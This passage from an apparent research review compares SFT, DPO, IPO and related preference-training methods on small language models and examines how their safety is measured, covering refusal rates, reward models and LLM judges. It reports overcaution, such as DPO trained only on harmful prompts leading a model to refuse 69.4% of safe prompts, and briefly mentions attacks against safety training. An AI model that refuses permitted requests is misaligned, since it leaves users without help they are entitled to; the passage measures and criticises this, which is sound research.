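The formulas predict a near-tie between DPO and IPO in a short run. At a margin of zero, each loss weights all pairs equally, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels the difference in scale between the two losses. By a margin of 1, DPO's weight has fallen by only 5% and IPO's by 20%. The two losses therefore produce similar updates until the margins have grown substantially.

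The gaps at 1.5 billion parameters are larger. Li trained a model with each method three times, using different random seeds. Every SFT run beat every IPO run, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. This is fairly good evidence that the order holds for these data and settings. All the runs were tested on the same problems, though, so the 2-point gap between SFT and IPO could shrink on another set.

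SFT may have led because of its training data. GSM8K's solutions are correct and state the final answer in a fixed format, so SFT teaches the model that format directly. The preference methods learned only from the model's own attempts. Li could have isolated the effect of the loss by running SFT on the preferred answers from the preference pairs.

SGRPO did best at 1.5 billion parameters but used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.23 for SFT and 0.33 for DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, it used far more GPU time than the offline methods and did slightly worse than most of them. Li suggests that the larger model solves enough problems to supply good answers to learn from. A program can check an arithmetic answer against a known result, so these experiments needed no AI labeller and provide little evidence about RLAIF, in which the labeller can be wrong.

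### Right answers in the wrong format

The models' scores at 3 billion parameters are lower than those at 1.5 billion because the main score counts only answers in the expected format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts a correct number in other formats:

| Model | Strict score | Flexible score |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
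| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

(The 3B rows come from the original runs, so the scores for SFT and DPO differ slightly from those in the first table.)

SFT raised the 3-billion-parameter model's strict score by about 7 points but lowered its flexible score by almost 19, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score even more. SFT narrowed the gap between the two scores from 52 to 26 points, which Li describes as partly fixing the format problem, but most of the narrowing came from the fall in the flexible score. The 3B results therefore don't show that any of these methods improved the model's arithmetic.

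The scoring rule also affects the reversal at 7 billion parameters. SimPO ranks first of five by the strict score and fourth by the flexible one. Its strict score is higher than its flexible score, which is odd because a looser rule should normally accept at least as many correct answers. Li takes this as a sign of unusually good formatting. The model may also have kept writing after its answer, causing the looser rule to pick up a later number.

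At 7 billion parameters, DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 7.4 points to 4.7 under the flexible score. At 1.5 billion, SFT led DPO on both scores. Format therefore doesn't fully explain this part of the reversal, but model size may not be the cause.

Li used LoRA at 7 billion parameters and full fine-tuning at the smaller sizes. To check whether this mattered, Li ran three of the methods both ways at 3 billion parameters and found no clear difference. But format errors dominate the scores at that size, so an effect on arithmetic would be hard to detect. Full fine-tuning at 7 billion would settle the question, but Li didn't have the hardware for it. SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion, possibly because a learning rate of one millionth was too low for SFT with LoRA.

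The test prompts also had no examples for the 0.5-billion-parameter models but eight worked examples for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. This doesn't affect comparisons of methods at the same size, but Li's estimate of about 50 points for the effect of model size includes the effect of the prompt.

### What the seeds conceal

A random seed determines choices such as the order of the training data, and researchers repeat runs with different seeds to see how much the results depend on chance. In OXRL's offline runs, the seed never reached PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data, so runs that were supposed to be independent were identical. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

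Li found the fault after the experiments, corrected it and repeated the 1.5B runs. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original result, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Li also repeated some of the 3B runs, including two DPO runs that scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The 0.5B and 7B results predate the correction, so a reported spread of zero there reflects the fault and doesn't mean that the methods are stable.

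The correction also weakens the claim that the choice of loss changes results by only about 1 percentage point. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of one another in the faulty runs, but are spread over 3.2 points in the corrected runs.

Li's other argument for that claim is a sweep of 20 preference losses, each run with five seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

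| Loss | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7 | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons against DPO, some would probably look significant by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse.

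The sweep has too few seeds to show that IPO and DPO are equally good. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point with 80% probability, but the scores vary too much for that. If two losses both have DPO's standard deviation of 2.3, the standard error of the difference is $2.3\sqrt{2/5}$, about 1.4 points. The corrected threshold requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points, so the sweep would usually miss an improvement of 3 or 4 points.

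The seed fault also affects the sweep. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was identical with all five seeds. Yet the test scores vary between seeds for all 20. The models always chose the most likely next token in the test, so identical models should have given identical answers. Li doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure.

ORPO's high rank is consistent with the other results at this size. Its loss includes the SFT loss on the preferred answer, and its score of 53.9% is close to the 54.4% for SFT alone, so the preference part of the loss may have contributed little.

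Li also tested the 1.5B models on harder mathematics problems and on general reasoning. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, SFT scored 27.0%, DPO scored 26.5%, and the other three methods scored in between. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Li describes the new order as a change in ranking, but the differences are too small to support that.

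The average score on three tests of general reasoning was 59.3% before training, 59.1% after SFT, 59.2% after DPO and 59.3% after IPO. Training on arithmetic therefore did no measurable harm, but the runs were short and the learning rate was low, so longer training could still have side effects.

### Settings tuned on larger models

Using one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for every method looks fair, but the same number means different things in different losses. SimPO is the clearest case in OXRL. Its loss is

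$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ sets a target for the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the values Li used, the average log-probability per token has to be 5 higher for the preferred answer to reach the target. Each of its tokens would then be about 148 times likelier than a token of the rejected answer, which hardly ever happens. The weight on a pair starts at $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and falls only to 0.60 when the gap reaches 1 per token.

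At these settings, SimPO therefore gives almost equal weight to every preference pair, and its loss has no reference model to limit how far the trained model changes. Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate with an unweighted version of DPO. SimPO's low scores in the smaller models may come from the choice of $\beta$, and a different value might remove much of the apparent reversal at 7 billion parameters.

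IPO can also need its own settings. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), most methods ran well on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of one millionth. For IPO to give good results, the researchers had to average log-probabilities over tokens, raise the regularisation constant to 0.8 and cut the learning rate to a tenth of that used for the other methods. These settings gave a target margin of 0.625 per token. For two answers of 100 tokens each, this equals a summed margin of 62.5, over twelve times the target of 5 in OXRL.

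Viano and colleagues also trained SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They found that each method's best settings could differ greatly from those at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they retuned the existing methods for the small models. A researcher who copies published settings from a 7-billion-parameter model to a small one may therefore be comparing how well each method tolerates the wrong settings.

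Their own method, RDPO, provides an example with numbers. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's ratings of the answers, and RDPO uses the gap between the two ratings, $\Delta_r$, to tell clear preferences from doubtful ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_r\right)$$

The constant $\beta_1$ controls how strongly the ratings influence the loss, with smaller values giving them more influence. The experiments with 7 and 8 billion parameter models used 0.1, but the best value for SmolLM2-1.7B was 0.005. For a rating gap of 1, this change raises the margin at which the loss equals $\log 2$ from 10 to 200.

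Viano and colleagues have no explanation for this difference, but one possible explanation follows from the formula. With a shift of 200 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on a pair with a rating gap of 1 stays close to 1 throughout any realistic run, while the weight on a pair with equal ratings starts at 0.5. The small model may have benefited from a consistently high weight on pairs with a clear preference. However, the loss then does little to limit how far the model optimises on those pairs, so the same setting could cause over-optimisation in a longer run.

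RDPO's answers beat those of the SmolLM2 starting models more than 90% of the time at all three sizes. The starting models appear to be raw pretrained ones, which are easy to beat, so the comparisons between trained models are more informative. In those, RDPO was clearly the best method at 1.7 billion parameters but came third at 135 million. For each method, the researchers used the epoch with the highest win rate against the starting model, which avoids penalising methods that peak early but makes the results somewhat optimistic.

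These results also matter for RLAIF, where developers often reduce an AI labeller's ratings to a single preferred answer before running DPO. The small models gained more than the large ones from keeping the ratings.

In a 2025 Stanford course project, two students trained Qwen 2.5-0.5B with SFT on 460,000 examples and then with DPO or IPO on UltraFeedback. A reward model compared the answers with those of a fixed baseline. The SFT model won 5% of the comparisons, the best DPO model just under 10%, and IPO about 3%, despite many attempts with different settings. The students also tried DPO on 2,500 pairs written by GPT-4.1-mini, which did no better than the UltraFeedback pairs. DPO's loss stayed close to 0.69, its value at a margin of zero, so the model had barely learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Because the project reports difficulties with one small model, its low score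 for IPO is weak evidence against the method.

### SFT, DPO or both

In OXRL, SFT and DPO are alternatives that start from the same model. Developers normally run DPO after SFT, so they also need to know what the second stage adds. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2 at 124 million parameters. The model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The researchers trained on 283,011 question pairs and measured accuracy on 40,430 others:

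| Training | Best accuracy | Passes over the data at that point |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% | 9 |
| DPO only | 89.46% | 7 |
| SFT for 3 passes, then DPO | 89.77% | 12 |
| SFT for 9 passes, then DPO | 90.05% | 14 |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model gained 0.18 points, or about 73 questions. Feng and Yang ran each version once and treat the differences as descriptive. In their earlier search for good settings, DPO on the same SFT model with the same learning rate and $\beta$ reached only 89.75%, slightly below SFT alone. The two DPO runs may have differed in length, but the gap between them is larger than the gain attributed to DPO.

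The similarity between SFT and DPO follows from the task. The preferred answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is the wrong one, and there are only two labels. If the model gives them the scores $z^+$ and $z^-$, the SFT loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+}+e^{z^-}} = -\log\sigma(z^+ - z^-)$$

The DPO loss in the paper has no reference model, so for two labels it becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(z^+ - z^-))$. This is the SFT loss with the scores multiplied by $\beta$, and Feng and Yang note that the two training signals are very similar here. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare on written answers, where DPO uses the rejected text and SFT does not.

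Other choices mattered more than DPO in this experiment. LoRA reduced the best accuracy by 2.2 points with SFT and 1.6 with DPO, and didn't shorten training. Increasing the training data from 2,830 to 283,000 pairs raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%. The LoRA result is a reason for caution about Pant's comparison, in which only DPO used LoRA. In OXRL, all the methods used LoRA at 7 billion parameters, so LoRA doesn't favour one method as directly.

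The available comparison of DPO and IPO with and without SFT on conversation uses Mistral 7B, which is above this report's size limit. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained it on UltraFeedback from three starting points: the model after SFT, the pretrained model, and Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10, DPO and IPO did poorly without SFT. KTO and CPO, a relative of DPO whose loss includes an SFT term, did about as well without SFT as with it.

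On MMLU, a test of knowledge, DPO and IPO instead did better without SFT. DPO scored 63.1% without SFT and 59.9% with it, and IPO scored 62.4% without it and 59.9% with it. SFT alone scored 60.9%. SFT seems to have taught the model how to hold a conversation while slightly lowering its performance on multiple-choice questions. Developers who relied only on MMLU would have reason to skip SFT, but the resulting model would be bad at answering people.

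Starting from the instruction-tuned model, Saeidi and colleagues compared further SFT with DPO and IPO:

| Method | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.47 | 37.7% | 49.5% |
| DPO | 7.51 | 33.6% | 68.2% |
| IPO | 7.60 | 38.1% | 67.0% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both preference methods scored far higher on it than SFT, perhaps partly because SFT imitated answers from GPT-3.5, whereas UltraFeedback's preferences came from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues warned about this mismatch in comparisons of SFT with AI feedback.

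DPO had the lowest GSM8K score in the comparison by Saeidi and colleagues, who trained on general conversations. It raised the score of Li's 7-billion-parameter model by 8 points, but Li trained on arithmetic problems. The effect of DPO on arithmetic thus depends heavily on the preference pairs, and neither result shows that DPO generally makes models better or worse at mathematics.

After SFT, all four preference methods scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 available pairs. This resembles the over-optimisation that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw in runs that peaked after a quarter of the data.

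### Similar scores, different internal changes

Test scores can stay almost the same while training changes how a model represents answers internally. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback. They included DPO but not IPO or SFT. GPT-5.4-mini scored the models on MT-Bench:

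| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from two ORPO results, every score is within 0.3 of the starting model's. Each average covers 80 turns, so if individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is also about 0.3. The differences in the table are therefore too small to rank the other five methods.

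ORPO's collapse on Llama and Qwen is far too large to be noise. Yet ORPO had the highest average in Li's sweep of 20 losses and did no obvious harm to SmolLM3. The two studies differ in models, data and use of LoRA, so it is uncertain why their results for ORPO differ.

Sinha and colleagues recorded the models' activations at the last token of each preferred and rejected answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the difference between the two sets of activations which answer was preferred. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about which answer was preferred, and a weighted sum can extract it.

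DPO made this harder in Llama and Qwen, KTO and GRPO made it easier, and PPO and SimPO changed it little. A second technique, which matches features between the original and trained models, suggested that DPO had rotated many shared features away from their original directions, while ORPO had mainly weakened them.

These measurements don't show that DPO damaged the models. Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher on MT-Bench after DPO, and a model can use information that a linear probe can't find. Sinha and colleagues didn't alter any of the features to see how the answers would change, so the link between the internal changes and behaviour is untested. The results matter for anyone who monitors a model with probes, because a probe built for the starting model may work less well after DPO, even if the model's answers look the same.

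### Recipes that developers use

Two recent small models show how much developers' recipes depend on the data. The recipe for one of them, SmolLM 3, pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model and always treats the larger model's answer as preferred, so nobody has to judge the pairs. On a harmful request, however, the larger model could write useful instructions while the smaller one refuses, so safety data would need a separate check.

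Menezes and colleagues used SFT for their Portuguese model after DPO failed to make it safer. Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters also favour SFT when good answers are available, but they come from arithmetic problems, which have a single correct result, and requests for help usually don't.

Published training recipes are weak evidence of how the losses themselves compare, because a developer needs only one combination of data, loss and settings that works and has little reason to run a controlled comparison with the alternatives.

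## How the safety of a small model is measured

Researchers measure a small model's safety by giving it a set of prompts and identifying which of its answers are refusals and which are harmful. A request for help with a burglary has no correct solution to check the answer against, as an arithmetic problem does, so researchers classify the answers using a list of refusal phrases, a reward model, a toxicity classifier or another language model. These methods measure different things, so the same answers can look safe by one method and unsafe by another.

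### The prompt sets

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, contains short harmful requests with no further context. Many ask for things that are easy to find. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, looked up 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests on Google and found the requested information for half of them. A model that fulfils such a request has failed to refuse, but it has given the user little that they couldn't find with a search engine.

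HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only. Half of the text requests resemble those in AdvBench, a quarter are for copyrighted text, and a quarter come with background material. In one of the requests with background material, the model is given a voter's profile and asked to write a personal email to convince her that there was election fraud. Mazeika and colleagues tried 20 requests of this kind and found that Google didn't help with any of them. These requests are a more realistic test, but a small model may fail to carry them out simply because it can't use the background material.

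*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs questions with answers from Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers checked each pair for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and drug abuse. The often quoted total of 333,963 is the number of labels, which cover 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts. The crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time, so an automatic judge that agrees with a single crowdworker at that rate does about as well as another crowdworker.

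Two other sets test for wrongful refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". All the questions are single English sentences.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five that were meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether they were. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts serves as a control. The researchers estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful, or up to about 1,400 of the 80,000. Harmful prompts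 are probably overrepresented in the hard subset, because models are more likely to refuse them, so some refusals counted as errors there may be correct.

### Harmful-prompt and benign refusal rates

The harmful-prompt refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. Both depend on recognising a refusal, and the cheapest way is string matching, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this with labels they assigned by hand. The hand-labelled figures below include partial refusals, in which the model refuses but also answers:

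| Model | Harmful prompts refused, by hand | By string matching | Harmless prompts refused, by hand | By string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 100% | 98% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 100% | 95.5% | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 36% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 96.5% | 67% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
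| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 96% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

For Mistral 7B without a system prompt, string matching counted 15 refusals of harmful prompts, while hand labeling counted 72. For GPT-4, string matching overcounted refusals of harmless prompts. It counted one answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

String matching is sometimes more accurate than this. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. The error therefore depends heavily on the model, which is a problem when comparing training methods. SFT on stock refusals teaches a model the phrases that string matching looks for, while a model trained with DPO may refuse in other words. String matching could then show a difference in safety when the models differ only in wording.

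Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum answer length can shift the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) by up to 30% under string matching. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to replace string matching.

The two refusal rates have to be read together because either one is easy to improve alone. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, and one that refuses half of all prompts at random scores 50% on both. Neither model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the table, Llama 2 refuses every harmful prompt with or without its system prompt, but the system prompt doubles the number of wrongful refusals, which only the benign refusal rate measures.

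Subtracting the refusal rate on safe prompts from the rate on unsafe prompts gives a single measure of how well a model separates the two, but it doesn't show which mistake the model makes. With hand-labelled responses, the difference is 40 points for Llama 2 with its system prompt and 34 for Mistral 7B without one, even though Llama 2 refuses far too many safe prompts and Mistral 7B refuses far too few unsafe ones.

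Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. A training method that raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts may therefore have made the model refuse more in general. The refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench doesn't predict how often ordinary users would be refused, because those prompts were chosen to provoke refusals.

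### Reward models and toxicity classifiers

To turn a reward model's scores into a safety rate, a researcher picks a threshold and counts the answers that score above it.

Training a reward model gives no basis for a score threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" answers, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged but could move every answer from "harmful" to "harmless". The scores also combine safety with fluency, relevance and anything else the labellers liked, so an answer may score low because it is dangerous or just because it is of poor quality.

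A toxicity classifier usually scores a single piece of text. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns scores on eight scales, including toxicity, insult, profanity and threat. Such a classifier can catch a model that produces abuse, but it is poorly suited to measuring refusals. Polite, accurate instructions for breaking into a house contain nothing abusive, and a refusal that quotes the user's insult might score as toxic. Ji and colleagues therefore label the question and answer together. A harmful question paired with an answer that steers the user away from harm counts as safe, and whether a bare "yes" is safe can depend on the question.

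### A language model as judge

A judge model takes the prompt, the answer and a definition of harm, and returns a verdict or a score. The judge may be a general model given suitable instructions or a classifier trained for the task, such as Llama Guard.

Under favourable conditions, judge models agree closely with people. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to judge versions of LLaMA 7B, which is above this report's size limit. On safety, its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 98.4% of the time. The prompts were direct harmful requests, and the judge had a good reference answer.

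*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse results. This 2026 audit tested four models, including the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on 100 HarmBench requests, mostly combined with attacks designed to get past safety training. Human labellers rated 1,437 of 6,642 answers harmful, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialised judges did little better than guessing, and slightly worse on answers from the smaller models than on the rest. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

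The two results are compatible. The audit included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. A judge that is right on 96% of answers and guesses on the other 4% is right 98% of the time. But if two training methods differ by only a few points, the 4% on which it guesses could decide which one looks safer.

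Judges have particular trouble with the kinds of answer weak models give. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 instruments on harmful prompts with a mixture of harmful and harmless answers. The harmless ones included off-topic text, repetitions of the prompt, and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. GPT-4o gave the empty promises an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1, although it was instructed to count them as safe. With a different set of instructions, it gave repetitions of the prompt an average of 4.7 out of 5, higher than the 4.0 it gave one group of harmful answers.

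Llama Guard made the opposite mistake. It gave an average score of only 0.08 out of 1 to harmful content presented as a negative example for educational purposes.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that LLM judges were more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Judges also often disagreed with each other about the same answer.

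Researchers can partly correct for these errors by checking a sample of the flagged answers by hand. Suppose a judge flags 40% of one model's answers as harmful and people confirm half of those they check, while it flags 30% of another model's answers and people confirm four-fifths. The corrected rates are 20% and 24%, so the second model now has the higher rate. This correction, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. To estimate those, people would also have to check some of the answers that it passed.

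### Telling inability from refusal

A small model can avoid giving harmful help without refusing. It may repeat the question, drift off the subject or write instructions that wouldn't work. String matching finds no refusal phrase in such an answer and counts it as compliance. A toxicity classifier probably counts it as safe, and a reward model gives it a low score because the answer is poor.

Judges can disagree because they define harm differently. Yang and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at a harmful task, so a model fails if it writes a program meant to record someone's keystrokes, even if the code is wrong. The first definition suits a developer who wants to know what damage a model could do today, but the second is better for comparing training methods because it separates what the model can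 do from whether it refuses. Without that separation, SFT could make a model look more dangerous just by making its answers more coherent.

Some evidence suggests that inability affects results in practice. HarmBench scores its copyright requests by whether the model reproduces the protected text, and the largest models did so more often. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't. On the other requests, where an attempt was enough, they found no relation between size and safety within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

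Several checks help to separate the two explanations:

- Sort answers into refusals, attempts and neither, and report all three shares. Empty, repetitive and off-topic answers belong in the third group.
- Give the model harmless tasks of the same form and difficulty. If it can't write a persuasive email about recycling, its failure to write one about election fraud says little about refusal.
- Score attempts and usefulness separately, so that broken instructions count as an attempt without counting as effective help.
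- Compare the model with a version that had the same amount of training on helpful answers only. If that version attempts the harmful tasks and the safety-trained one declines them, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.
- Test the judge on random harmless paragraphs and on answers to other prompts, as Mazeika and colleagues did. A judge that flags these will also misread an incoherent model.

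### The OPT-350M study

Pant compared the safety of SFT and DPO in OPT-350M, a model with well below 1 billion parameters. Four versions of the model each answered the same 50 harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones. A public reward model from OpenAssistant scored the answers, and most scores fell between −10 and 3. An answer to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2.

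| Model | Harmless answers | Average score, harmful prompts | Helpful answers | Average score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

SFT alone had the highest harmlessness rate, although the abstract states that SFT followed by DPO was best on every measure. The models rank differently by average score on harmful prompts, and these averages differ by at most 0.16. SFT followed by DPO has the second-highest harmlessness rate but the lowest average score.

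SFT's lead over DPO in harmlessness is 12 points, or 24 harmless answers against 18. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{50}+\frac{0.36\times 0.64}{50}}\approx 0.098$$

A 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest advantage for DPO to a large one for SFT. SFT's improvement over the base model, which Pant gives as 14%, amounts to three prompts.

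The same quantities show how many prompts a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.48\times 0.52+0.36\times 0.64)}{0.12^2}\approx 260$$

prompts per model, about five times as many as the study used.

However, the samples weren't independent, because every model answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for all the models and others are hard for all of them, and a paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the prompts where two models differ. If SFT and DPO were equally safe, each such prompt would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. SFT must have been ahead on six more of these prompts than DPO, but that can happen in several ways:

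| Only SFT's answer harmless | Only DPO's answer harmless | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 18% |
| 15 | 9 | 31% |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two models' results were unrelated, while the difference in the first row would be significant at the 5% level. The paper gives only totals, so we can't tell which row applies. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. If the two models differed on 28% of prompts, as in the middle row, about 150 prompts would be enough to detect a 12-point gap.

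The helpfulness results are clearer. SFT's 34-point gain over the base model has an interval of about 16 to 52 points, even if the samples are treated as independent. But SFT's 10-point lead over DPO and the further 10-point gain from adding DPO after SFT could both be due to chance.

The study has confounds that more prompts would not remove, including SFT's second pass over the data and DPO's use of LoRA. Pant selected the harmful prompts by searching for the words "kill", "murder" and "rape". This leaves out fraud, drugs and most other kinds of harm, and it can let in harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

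Answers were cut off after 50 tokens, about a tenth of the length HarmBench uses. An answer that opens with a polite preamble may be cut off before its harmful part, and the reward model may give a lower score to an answer that ends mid-sentence.

Pant set both thresholds by inspecting sample answers, and the average scores on harmful prompts all lie within 0.7 of the harmlessness threshold of −3. If many individual answers also score close to −3, a slightly different threshold could change the order of the models. An answer that scores −2.5 counts as "harmless" after a harmful prompt but "unhelpful" after an ordinary one, so the harmlessness rate measures general quality by a looser standard on a different set of prompts.

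The reward model was trained partly on HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic data used to train the SFT and DPO models. It may therefore give high scores to answers that resemble that data, including ones that falsely claim not to understand a harmful request. This could favour SFT in particular, since SFT trains a model to copy the preferred answers directly.

The base model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant answers, which the reward model scored very low. An empty answer to a harmful request does no harm, but here it counted as harmful, so the base model's true harmlessness rate may be higher than 42%. Only three more harmless answers would bring it level with SFT.

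## What each method does to safety

Preference training can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the pairs of answers it uses. Some researchers train on pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, and others on pairs that rank ordinary chat answers by quality. Few use models below 4 billion parameters, so much of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion.

### Pairs from harmful prompts only

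Suppose the prompt in every preference pair is a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected response is a harmful answer. A policy that refuses only harmful requests can then have the same DPO or IPO loss as one that refuses everything, because both losses are computed only on the prompts in the data. The parameters that produce a refusal for one prompt also affect similar prompts, so training can make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

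An experiment in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, shows how large this effect can be. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion v2.1, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on prompts built from local forum and Reddit posts. GPT-4o wrote refusals to the unsafe prompts, and SEA-Lion's own answers served as the rejected ones. Each safe prompt had only one answer, so DPO, which needs pairs of answers, couldn't use the safe prompts, but KTO could.

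The researchers tested each model on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts:

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts with a toxic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.3% | 0.2% | 50.5% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| DPO without SFT | 92.7% | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| KTO without SFT | 76.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% | 8.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
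| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

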